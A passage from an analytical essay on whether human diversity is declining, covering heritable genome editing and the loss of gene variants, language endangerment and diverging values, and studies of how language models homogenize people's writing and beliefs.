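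Many countries prohibit heritable editing, but Kornienko goes too far in writing that it is banned worldwide. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found 75 countries that prohibited it, five of them with exceptions. They found none that expressly permitted it, but some countries had no relevant rule. In the United States, a clause that Congress first passed in 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

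Few couples need embryo editing to avoid a serious genetic disease, because most can select a healthy embryo instead. Undark cites an estimate that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass the disorder to every embryo. Editing also requires IVF, which accounted for only 2.6% of American babies born in 2023. Editing could become common only if many parents used it against ordinary diseases or to give their children desirable traits. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, said at a 2025 conference in Berkeley that enhancement was the only use for it.

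### The evolutionary harm argument and Powell's replies

Critics feared a loss of human variety long before anybody could edit an embryo. According to Powell, the activist Jeremy Rifkin claimed in 1983 that an increasingly uniform population would become more susceptible to disease. The geneticist David Suzuki and the writer Peter Knudtson argued that even small losses of variety could have grave consequences. In 2004 Baylis and Jason Scott Robert raised the concern that reduced variation would leave the species less able to meet new challenges. They listed this among several objections to genetic enhancement in a paper that argued people would develop it anyway.

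Powell calls the combined case the evolutionary harm argument. All versions assume that genetic engineering would substantially reduce human genetic variation, but he doubts this for four main reasons.

His most important reason is that most of the variation between people, about 70% by his estimate, is neutral, meaning it makes no difference to survival or reproduction. Customers won't pay to change DNA that does nothing, so engineers will leave it alone and it will go on accumulating mutations.

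Newer genetics research supports this conclusion but not all of the reasoning. Powell treats neutral variation as much the same thing as "junk DNA", but most of the variants that geneticists have linked to common diseases lie outside the DNA that encodes proteins, and many of them affect how active a gene is. Engineers would therefore have good reason to edit some DNA that older accounts dismissed as junk. But the 70% figure is probably too low. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands et al., 2014) estimates that selection is preserving only about a twelfth of the genome, so engineers would probably leave a larger share of variation untouched than Powell thought.

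Preserving neutral variation may do little good. In the monkeyflowers, genome-wide diversity did not predict which populations recovered from drought. Powell argues that neutral DNA is a reserve from which evolution can build new functions. That may be important over hundreds of thousands of years, but it is little help against a disease that arrives within one generation.

He also argues that parents can choose the same trait without choosing the same genes. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 places in the genome to height, so two tall people may share few of the relevant variants. This argument applies better to breeding than to editing. A breeder who selects for height accepts any combination of genes that produces it, whereas a clinic has to choose particular sites to edit and will probably choose those that scientists understand best. In the model that Visscher and colleagues use,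 clinics edit the ten variants with the largest expected effects on a disease, giving each edited child two copies of the protective version of each, so all edited children would be identical at those ten sites.

Powell also argues that parents want different things for their children, because cultures and individuals disagree about what makes a good life. He adds that some female animals prefer rare males, so an unusual child might do well at finding a partner, but the guppies he cites are little evidence of what parents would choose. Sperm banks offer better evidence. In 2011 the Danish sperm bank Cryos stopped accepting red-haired donors because too few customers wanted them, though its director said their sperm sold well in Ireland. Customers' tastes were similar in many countries but not all. Gyngell accepts that parents disagree about the good life, but expects them to disagree much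 less about what makes a good immune system.

Finally, Powell expects migration and marriage between groups to break up any genetically uniform populations that engineering creates. This would work if one rich country edited its children and its neighbours did not. But mixing can restore a lost variant only if someone elsewhere still carries it, and it also spreads edited variants to people who were never edited themselves.

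He says his conclusion is most secure when individuals make their own reproductive decisions, and less secure when a coercive state makes them. The strength of his four replies depends on whether genetic engineering is nearly universal or compulsory.

| Reply | If nearly all parents choose editing | If states compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Most variation is neutral | Holds | Holds, unless states clone people |
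| One trait can come from many genotypes | Fails at the edited sites | Fails at the edited sites |
| Parents want different things | Holds better for personality than for health | Fails |
| Mixing dissolves uniform pockets | Fails if clinics everywhere make the same edits | Holds if some states don't take part |

Genetic engineering would hardly reduce total genetic diversity, even if everyone used it. Particular variants are at much greater risk of being lost. Powell thinks gene banks could restore a lost variant, but that helps only if somebody has stored it and people can still use it in time.

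### How quickly a variant would disappear

Suppose that in each generation clinics remove a certain variant from a share u of all births. If its frequency is p₀ at the start, its frequency after t generations is

p₀(1 − u)ᵗ.

| Share of births edited | Left after 3 generations | Left after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 92% | 77% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost nothing |

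The first row shows what would happen if IVF were as common everywhere as it is in the United States and clinics removed the variant from every IVF baby. Three generations take about 80 years and ten take nearly 300, so even if every IVF patient agreed to remove the variant, the effect would stay small for a long time.

In the model, carriers are no more likely than other people to use editing, edited people have as many children as anyone else, and mutation creates no new copies of the variant. Clinics also keep removing the same variant, although in reality medical opinion could change several times in ten generations.

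The model's assumption that each generation's editing is unrelated to the last matters even more, because families might pass on their attitude to editing. If the same 10% of families refuse in every generation and marry only one another, while everybody else edits, the variant falls to a tenth of its old frequency in the first generation and then stays there. If the families who refuse also have more children, as the Amish do, the variant becomes more common again.

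A rare variant can also survive in many people. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene today, about 160 million copies of it exist among 8 billion people. After three generations with 90% of births edited, about 160,000 would remain. If a single copy protected its carrier against a new disease, there would be twice as many survivors as in the earlier case of one person in 100,000.

Some variants, however, such as the HIV-resistance variant, give strong protection only to people with two copies. At a frequency of 1%, about one person in 10,000 has two copies, which is about 800,000 people worldwide. At 0.001%, the expected number of people with two copies is less than one. The variant would still exist after three generations, but probably nobody would have the protection.

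### Why traits could converge while DNA stays varied

A few edits can change a trait a great deal. Visscher and colleagues predict that editing ten variants would reduce the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes among edited people from 10% to 0.2%, and that of major depression from 15% to about 9%. Editing five variants would lower LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease, by about five standard deviations. They conclude that fears about diversity are "mostly unfounded", because tens of thousands of other sites would still vary. That variation would keep people's genomes diverse overall, but their traits could still become more alike.

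Their predictions may be too optimistic, because they assume that the variants statistically linked to a disease also cause it. Scientists have confirmed this for very few variants. If the two most influential of the ten variants for heart disease had no effect, the predicted reduction would shrink from 32-fold to less than tenfold. An edit against one disease could also make another more dangerous, as the HIV-resistance variant does with West Nile virus. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in the same journal, *Nature*, under a title that describes editing embryos against disease as "unsafe and unproven".

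Even if the predictions are right, shifting everybody's trait in the same direction doesn't by itself make people more alike. Suppose a trait depends partly on ten sites, that each site has two equally common versions, and that each copy of the better version raises the trait by 0.1 standard deviations. The average person has ten of the twenty possible better copies. Giving everybody all twenty raises the average by a full standard deviation, but these sites accounted for only 5% of the variance, so the standard deviation shrinks by about 2.5%. If the trait were height, people would be taller but would differ almost as much as before.

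Diseases can be different, because a person either develops a disease or doesn't. The same kind of shift could move nearly everyone below the level of risk at which diabetes appears, even though their levels of risk would still differ.

Other traits would converge if parents aimed for the same target. Suppose genes account for half of the variance in a trait, and all parents have their child's genetic value moved halfway to a shared ideal. The genetic variance would fall to a quarter of what it was and the total variance to 62.5%, so the standard deviation would still be 79% of its original value. If everyone had identical genes for the trait, it would still be 71%, because upbringing and chance would still make people differ.

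Genetic engineering would make people less alike if only some parents used it. If editing raised a trait by one standard deviation in half of all children, the trait's variance would rise by a quarter. Visscher and colleagues find a similar pattern for disease, where inequality in risk falls only when more than half the population has edited genomes. Any convergence would therefore probably follow a long period of greater difference, mostly between people whose parents could afford editing and those whose parents could not.

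### How sensible choices can add up to a loss

Gyngell uses the peppered moth to show that a change can help every individual and still endanger the group. Before the Industrial Revolution, pale moths blended in with the light bark of English trees, and birds ate more of the dark ones. Turning every dark moth pale would have improved each one's chance of surviving, but it would also have removed the form that did well once soot had blackened the trees. The dark form may not have existed before the Industrial Revolution, since Arjen van 't Hof and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the mutation behind it arose around 1819, but Gyngell's argument doesn't depend on the date.

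Gyngell and Thomas Douglas apply similar reasoning to parents in *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (2015). The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which parents choose their children's traits with little interference from the state. Gyngell and Douglas argue that choices about height, immunity and some cognitive traits could each make sense for a family and leave society worse off. Part of the advantage of being tall, for example, comes from being taller than other people. If all parents added ten centimetres to their children's height, the children would gain no advantage over one another and would need more food. This would be a collective loss even though heights would vary as much as before.

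When parents choose a popular variant of an immune gene, some of the harm could fall on their own family, because a virus that adapts to the variant threatens the people who carry it. Parents would therefore have a reason to choose a rarer variant, if they could tell which one would be useful.

The interests of families and society conflict more clearly over ways of thinking. Gyngell cites evidence that people who are good at ignoring irrelevant information tend to do worse on tests of creativity. But they may find it easier to concentrate at school, so each couple might choose this trait for their child even though society needs some people without it. Extroversion is similar, because extroverts report being happier but introverts are better at some tasks. Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu develop the point in *Great Minds Think Different* (2020), though they think the state should generally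 defer to informed parents.

The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. Gyngell draws on the social scientist Scott Page, who argues that a group's variety of approaches can matter more than the ability of its members. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem often cited for this claim is trivial and has no bearing on real groups. Genetic scores also currently explain only a few percent of the differences in personality between people, so clinics couldn't make everyone an extrovert even if all parents asked.

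Parents have already made one choice about their children's genes on a large scale, by choosing their sex. Many South Korean couples wanted a son and used ultrasound and abortion to get one, and in 1990 the country recorded about 116 newborn boys for every 100 girls. A generation later, there were too few women for the men who hoped to marry. The ratio at birth had returned to normal by about 2007, largely because parents had come to value daughters more. But sex is an unusually visible trait, and birth statistics showed the shortage of girls every year. A shortage of some immune variant would be much harder to notice.

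### Whether engineering could add variety

Engineering could also produce kinds of people who would never be born otherwise. Gyngell explains that genes close together on a chromosome usually pass to children together, which limits the combinations that reproduction can produce. Useful traits are also less likely to evolve if every intermediate step is harmful. If the atmosphere changed, for instance, people might need several alterations to their breathing at once, each of which would be a handicap without the others. An engineer could make them all in one generation. Powell adds that engineers could use genes from other species or genes they had designed.

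Genetic engineering would increase variety only if parents made different choices. Gyngell cites Julian Savulescu's idea that free parents would carry out "experiments in reproduction", but warns that in the early years clinics may know only a few beneficial variants and offer the same ones to everybody. Safety rules would make this more likely. Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting edits to combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people. That is sensible for the child, since nobody knows what an untried combination will do, but it would prevent parents from trying new ones.

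Kornienko examines two fears about people becoming less alike, that enhanced people could become a separate species or lose their human nature. She thinks either outcome would require a totalitarian state that controlled reproduction. Even a difference at 6 million genetic positions, twice the usual number between two people, might not make a new species, and no plausible enhancement programme would change that many. To become a separate species, enhanced people would also have to stop having children with everyone else. She mentions Galápagos finches that became reproductively isolated within two generations, but expects some enhanced and unenhanced people to have children together unless a government prevented them. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, since some parents would want a musician and others an athlete.

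This argument is convincing about new species, but a genetic variant can be lost with much less control. A few marriages between two groups could keep them from becoming separate species, but would not bring back a variant that clinics were removing from both. Clinics could do that without coercion if they all followed the same medical guideline and parents agreed.

### Liberty, light regulation and prohibition

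*The principle of genomic liberty*, an essay from the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that promotes human genetic engineering, proposes that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes. The right would be especially strong for parents who don't want to intervene at all, and parents would also have a strong right to pass on their own genes and traits. These protections are aimed at the case Powell worries about, in which a state makes the decisions. They would also protect families who refuse editing, and in the uptake model such families can preserve a variant indefinitely.

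Liberty protects diversity less if parents freely choose the same thing. *The principle of genomic liberty* would let the state restrict choices that do extreme harm to other citizens, but no couple does extreme harm by picking the same immune gene as everybody else. The harm comes from all the couples' choices combined, as with Stefánsson's many small risks. The essay also strongly protects parents' choice to bring a child closer to the median for a trait, which reduces variation in that trait.

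A ban would prevent such a loss if it held everywhere and covered both embryo selection and editing. It would also rule out the reductions in disease that Visscher and colleagues predict, and any chance to add variety. Couples might travel to countries with looser laws, and governments might allow enhancement for fear that other countries would overtake them. In one international survey, 64% of respondents in India supported using gene editing to raise intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Bans can also fail within a country. In 1987 South Korea prohibited doctors from revealing the sex of a fetus, but three years later the sex ratio at birth reached 116 boys per 100 girls.

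Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu prefer "regulatory parsimony", under which the state makes only the rules it needs to prevent serious harm, and keeps them simple and the same for everybody. One such rule could restrict edits to the immune genes, where variety has the clearest value, and another could require clinics to report which variants they remove. Regulators would probably have time to notice a problem early while few people used the technology. If clinics removed a variant from 10% of births, its frequency would take nearly two centuries to halve. At 90% it would fall tenfold in one generation, so regulators who waited for proof of harm would act too late. Light regulation makes sense at low uptake, provided that someone counts the removals from the beginning and the rules become stricter as uptake rises. Regulators could still overlook a valuable variant outside the immune genes.

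## Whether human cultures and ways of thinking are converging

People can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether cultures are converging, because cultures have no agreed units to count, whereas geneticists can count the copies of a variant. By "converging", people may mean that there are fewer distinct groups, that groups differ less from one another, or that people within each group differ less, and diversity can fall in one of these ways while rising in another.

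Suppose farmers in four villages rest their fields for an average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 years in every ten, respectively. Within each village, half the farmers rest theirs for one year more than the village average and half for one year less. The table shows three things that might happen next, with each spread given as a standard deviation in years.

| | Villages | Spread between village averages | Spread within villages |
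|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| The two extreme villages absorb the others, and everyone conforms | 2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Families move until every village has the same mixture | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Every farmer moves halfway towards an adviser's figure of 5 years | 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

When two villages absorb the others, there are fewer groups and no dissenters, but the groups differ more than before. When families move around, the villages become identical while each becomes more varied. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Creative Destruction* (2002) that trade often does the same to cities, making them more alike while giving each more choice. Every individual practice can survive this mixing, but one that works only when a whole village follows it may still be lost, because no village follows it any more. Only the shared adviser reduces differences both between villages and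 within them.

None of these measures shows whether a rare practice survives. Hungry farmers could learn to rest their fields from a single village that still does so, but a survey average could easily miss that village.

### The loss of languages

Languages are the best evidence that the number of distinct human groups is falling. The reference work *Ethnologue* lists a little over 7,000 living languages and classes about 44% of them as endangered, usually because children are no longer learning them. About half of all languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers each, and half of humanity speaks one of roughly two dozen languages as a mother tongue.

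In 2022, Lindell Bromham and colleagues compared 6,511 languages on 51 possible causes of endangerment. They projected that the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and that some 1,500 languages might have no speakers by 2100. Much of the projected loss follows from the ages of current speakers. If only grandparents speak a language today, it will probably have no fluent speakers in fifty years unless somebody revives it.

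Languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent more years at school, but contact with other languages did not by itself predict endangerment. Roads make it easier to leave for a town where nobody speaks the village language, and most schools teach in the national language. These findings are correlations, but the influence of schools is well documented. For example, boarding schools in the United States and Canada punished Indigenous children for speaking their own languages.

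When a language dies, practical knowledge can be lost with it. Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte (2021) examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, and found that more than 75% were recorded in only one language. The true share may be lower, since researchers will have missed some uses. Many of the remedies may also not work. But a people that switches language can keep much of its culture. Most Irish people speak English at home, yet Ireland still has its own customs and institutions. So although the number of languages is falling fast, the number of distinct ways of life is probably falling more slowly.

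### Values have moved apart

In the World Values Survey, however, countries moved apart by one measure on 27 of 40 questions about values. The survey has questioned representative samples of adults in seven rounds since 1981, and these 40 questions appeared in every round. The data run to 2022 and include 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part at least twice. The measure is the standard deviation of countries' average answers to a question, which grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

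Between the first and latest surveys of each country, the share of people who chose obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike, as in the example where two villages absorb the others.

Differences within countries show no general trend, since they grew in some countries and shrank in others. In the United States, groups of like-minded citizens moved further apart on political issues, mainly between 2008 and 2020.

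These results are strong evidence against a world monoculture in ordinary people's values. They are weaker evidence against Hanson's argument, which is about elites and the norms that decide whether societies last. Countries can differ more and more over divorce while their birth rates all fall. Fertility is below the replacement rate in Sweden, Iran and Thailand, for example, although their people disagree about a great deal. The growing similarity between neighbouring countries would also fit Hanson's argument, since he allows that as many as ten deep cultures may be left.

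The divergence may also be a stage in a slower convergence. When almost everyone in every country condemns homosexuality, countries hardly differ. If attitudes soften in some countries first, the spread between countries grows, then shrinks if the others follow. The spread on the most divergent questions rose mainly in the earlier rounds and then levelled off, which is consistent with either slow convergence or a lasting division. Average attitudes on those questions have hardly changed so far in Asia and Africa.

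### How one model can influence many people

People who ask the same chatbot for advice all draw on one source, whereas different friends would usually give them different advice. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If a model this widely used has a recurring flaw in its reasoning, people who have never met can pick up the same flaw, when they would otherwise have made different mistakes.

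A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software picks among them partly at random. The model first learns these probabilities from a vast collection of human writing. Developers then train it to give answers that people, or a program that imitates their judgements, score highly. In theory, a standard method of doing this makes the new probability of each answer proportional to

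p × e^(r/β),

where p is the answer's old probability, r is its score, and β sets how strongly the model stays near its old behaviour. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 30%. If raters score the river one point higher than the others and β is 0.5, the river's share rises to 83%. If they score all three equally, the shares don't change. A mild preference that most raters share can therefore remove much of the variety that was in the original writing.

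*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites several studies in which models' outputs were less varied after this stage of training than before it. Some of that narrowing is deliberate, since a chatbot's advice on how to treat a burn, for example, should not vary widely.

### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models and reported on 25 in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

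When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were almost as similar as answers from a single model, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same sentence, word for word, when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

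Random pairs make a weak comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure for random pairs as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. Answers are therefore more alike than their shared topic explains, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

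The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers, they saw two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label the metaphors in 2,150 answers from the original project and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers used a river. They dispute the description of two clusters, but answers that share one metaphor 80% or 90% of the time are about as uniform. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers to other requests would probably vary more.

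Neither team compared the models with people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and people might choose that metaphor very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that a chatbot had written most of them. If that is common, researchers may soon find it hard to measure how varied people's answers are when they don't use chatbots.

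### Whether users can get variety back

Users can recover some variety by changing the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings on 15 models and 12 topics, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The answers went from being as varied as 3.3 equally common ideas to as varied as 4, a change small enough to be due to chance. More answers also became impossible to classify, which makes both results less certain.

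Switching to another model probably helps a little. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about 8 of their 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable, and 1 if each model gave only its own kind of answer. So the models' answers differ somewhat, though they overlap a good deal.

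Experiments with people also give mixed results. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers judged the stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from a chatbot, but those stories were more similar to one another. When Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025) instead took the ideas from ten chatbot "personas" with different backgrounds and tastes, the stories were as varied as those that people wrote unaided. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people a mixture of human and chatbot ideas before asking for their own. Those who saw many chatbot ideas produced a more varied collection than those who saw none. A model can therefore widen or narrow a group's range of ideas, depending on how varied its suggestions are and what they replace.

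Go is the clearest case of a machine adding variety. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture*, describe how the program AlphaGo, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that professionals found very strange. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Some of their new moves differed from both older human play and AlphaGo's. But a game of Go has a winner, so the program could discover that an unusual move was good, and players could check that it was. A chatbot that learns from raters' approval has no such way to test whether an unusual way of running a school works.

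### Writing across cultures

A model that fits one culture better than others can also make cultures more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Each participant had only ever lived in one country. Some, chosen at random, received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, while the others wrote without them.

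The model often suggested pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the festival. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19%. About half the text in the Indians' essays came from the model. Both groups wrote faster with it, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted and edited suggestions in more of their tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made Indians write more like Americans. This affected style as well as subject, since some Indians described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. In terms of the four villages, the gap between the groups narrowed because one moved towards the other.

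The experiment shows what happens while people use the tool, but not that Indians kept writing like Americans afterwards or that anyone's favourite food changed. The participants worked in English on an international website, so they may not represent most Indians. The bias was partly a default, since in an early check the model offered Indian suggestions once the writer had mentioned something Indian. But people typing quickly often accept defaults, and word processors don't usually let them instruct the model beforehand.

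### Feedback between models and beliefs

If people absorb a model's opinions and developers then train the next model on what those people write, the same opinions can keep circulating between people and models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a mathematical model of one AI and many users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user gathers evidence, reports a belief to the AI, and then treats the AI's combined belief as independent advice. But the AI's belief already includes the user's own, so the user counts the same evidence twice and reports the result back to the AI.

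The group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. Above this threshold, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Early errors therefore come to outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

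That threshold is very low for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it applies only if the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If the AI averages instead, giving each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, meaning users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent evidence pull beliefs back towards the truth.

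They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four political and social questions. Another copy played a trusted authority that summarised everyone's opinions. After many rounds of consulting the authority, the group converged on an extreme position every time. But copies of one model, instructed to trust the authority, may have agreed much more readily than people would.

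The evidence from real users is less clear. Qiu and colleagues examined about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models on a free website over a year. They measured how closely related the concepts in users' own messages were. For concepts about morality, politics and religion, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with the older GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity fell after these switches on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

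They call this early-stage evidence, and a drop in variety could have other causes. For example, a new version of a chatbot may be better at certain tasks, so people use it more for those tasks. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models which learn repeatedly from other models' output lose the uncommon parts of the original data first, which puts rare knowledge at particular risk. Suppose one text in a million describes a certain farming practice, and a new model learns only from a million texts that the previous model wrote. Even if the previous model mentions the practice as often as people did, there is a 37% chance that none of those texts will (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid this decline, known as model collapse, by keeping the original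 human data and adding the new text to it.

People can lose rare knowledge even if the data survive, which Andrew Peterson calls knowledge collapse. In his simulation, people can learn from the full range of sources at full price or from an AI that offers mostly common views at a discount. With a 20% discount, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The collapse isn't inevitable, because people in the simulation can still choose the full range of sources when they think rare knowledge is valuable. But people may not see the value of an old farming practice until the soil fails, after everybody has stopped learning it.

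### From narrow outputs to lasting changes in people

Rios-Sialer goes further, calling homogenization an existential risk. The argument is that people will become less able to imagine alternatives if models offer too little variety. Many small losses of this kind could add up to knowledge collapse, less innovation and a gradual loss of human influence over culture.

The paper's new data come from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Rios-Sialer asked it for a short love story about a nurse and had three other models classify 201 of the stories. About 73% had a female nurse and 2% a male one. Nearly all were about a man and a woman, and none were about a same-sex couple. Among stories that made the nurse's sex clear, roughly one nurse in forty was a man, compared with about one in nine registered nurses in the United States. When the story had to begin with a nurse and "his partner", about 20% of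 the couples were same-sex.

The model clearly exaggerated a real pattern, but the experiment used a small, older model and a single request. It had no readers, so it can't show that such stories change anyone's ideas about nurses. For the effects on people, Rios-Sialer relies on other writers and on a comparison with social media, whose recommendation systems have contributed to polarisation and violence. But polarisation drives groups apart, which is a different danger from making everybody alike.

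The larger claim is true only if people keep the narrower habits when they aren't using the model. There is a little evidence that they can. Qinghan Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over several days. When those students later worked without it, they were no longer more creative, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the other students, even after 30 days. In about 280,000 talks on academic YouTube channels, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that speakers used words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", more frequently after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had helped to write, and a change in word choice is much smaller than the loss of a way of life.

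Thirty days is also too short to show the permanent loss that an existential catastrophe requires. A company with its own chatbot could run a much better test by giving a random group of users a model that gives more varied answers for a year, then comparing what they and other users write and believe when they aren't using the chatbot.

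## When a loss of diversity is irreversible

Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear. A farmer who plants a week late never gets that week back, even if the harvest is as good as ever. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), a loss is irreparable if nobody can restore the earlier state or if what they can do isn't enough, which is closer to what most people mean by irreversible. Even if scientists could bring back a lost gene variant in forty years, that would be too late for anyone facing a plague next winter.

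Four questions are more useful here than a yes or no:

1. Does a record of the lost thing survive?
2. Can anyone turn the record back into a living person, practice or language?
3. How long would that take, compared with the threat?
4. Would anyone still want to do it?

One bad answer is enough to make a loss permanent in practice. The answers can change after the loss, because archives burn and scientists invent new methods.

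| What is lost | Possible record | How people could restore it | Likely time | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gene variant | A DNA sequence or frozen cells | Edit embryos or clone cells | A generation to reach any adults | Parents, once it is useful |
| A rare combination of many variants | One person's whole genome | Edit many sites at once, or clone | The same, but reproduction breaks it up again | Very few parents |
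| A spoken language | Texts, dictionaries, recordings | Adults learn it and raise children in it | A generation or two | People who need it or feel it is theirs |
| A way of life | Descriptions, tools, ruins | People relearn it by practice | Years to generations | People whom it suits better than how they live now |

### What a gene bank can and can't do

In one reply to the evolutionary harm argument, Powell says that even if engineering gave everyone the same version of a gene, the loss "would not be irreversible". A wild species cannot recover a complex set of genes once it has lost them, but people can keep gene banks, much like the seed vault in Norway, and retrieve a gene long after its last carrier has died. Engineering and cloning could then spread it quickly.

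Biobanks can record even rare genetic variants. UK Biobank has sequenced the whole genomes of about 490,000 volunteers. If one person in 100,000 carries a variant, a random sample of that size would include about five carriers, and the chance of missing the variant altogether would be under 1%. But more than nine in ten of the volunteers are white, so UK Biobank probably doesn't include a variant that exists only among one people in New Guinea.

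Turning the record back into a person is much harder, so the comparison with seeds is misleading. During Syria's civil war, researchers lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo. In 2015 they withdrew duplicates from the Norwegian vault and planted them in Lebanon and Morocco, and by 2017 they had sent fresh seed back. They needed fields, water and labour. Stored human DNA can't develop into a person on its own. A laboratory has to edit the variant into an embryo, or clone a stored cell, and a woman has to carry the pregnancy.

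Like seeds, frozen embryos can stay viable for decades. In 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo that had spent more than thirty years in storage. But embryos stay frozen only while someone keeps topping up the liquid nitrogen. When a storage tank in Cleveland failed in 2018, a clinic lost more than 4,000 eggs and embryos over one weekend. A DNA sequence on paper would survive a power cut, but people would need far more technology to use it than to use an embryo.

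A bank is therefore least useful in disasters where inherited resistance would matter most. If medicine has failed because laboratories and power stations have stopped working, nobody can edit a stored variant into embryos either, but people who already carry the variant can survive and have children without any equipment.

Someone would also have to know which variant to restore. If the last carriers of the HIV-resistance variant had died before anyone could study them, the variant would have been one unremarkable entry among hundreds of millions in a database. Scientists could expose stored living cells to a new virus and see which survived, but they can't do that with a sequence.

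### What mutation can replace

While humanity is this large, mutation soon restores any single-letter DNA variant that is lost. When a parent passes on a copy of the genome, each position has roughly a one in 80 million chance of changing, and about a one in 250 million chance of changing to one particular letter. With 130 million births a year and two copies in each child, any given single-letter variant should arise again in about one newborn a year.

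A mutation carried by one newborn protects almost nobody, though, and smaller populations wait longer for it to appear. If a plague left 80,000 people, with perhaps 2,400 births a year, the same mutation would take about 50,000 years on average to appear again. Larger mutations are rarer still. The HIV-resistance variant is missing a stretch of 32 DNA letters, and geneticists think everyone who has it inherited it from a single ancestor.

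A combination can disappear while every part of it survives. Suppose resistance to some disease requires at least one copy of each of ten variants, which people inherit independently, and each variant makes up 10% of the copies of its gene. The chance that a person has all ten is

(1 − 0.9²)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000006,

which gives about 490 people among 8 billion. If each variant falls to 5%, the expected number is less than one. A geneticist who counted variants would report that none had been lost. Restoring the combination in one person wouldn't restore it in the population, because someone with a single copy of each variant passes all ten to a child only once in 1,024 times.

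### Lessons from endangered species

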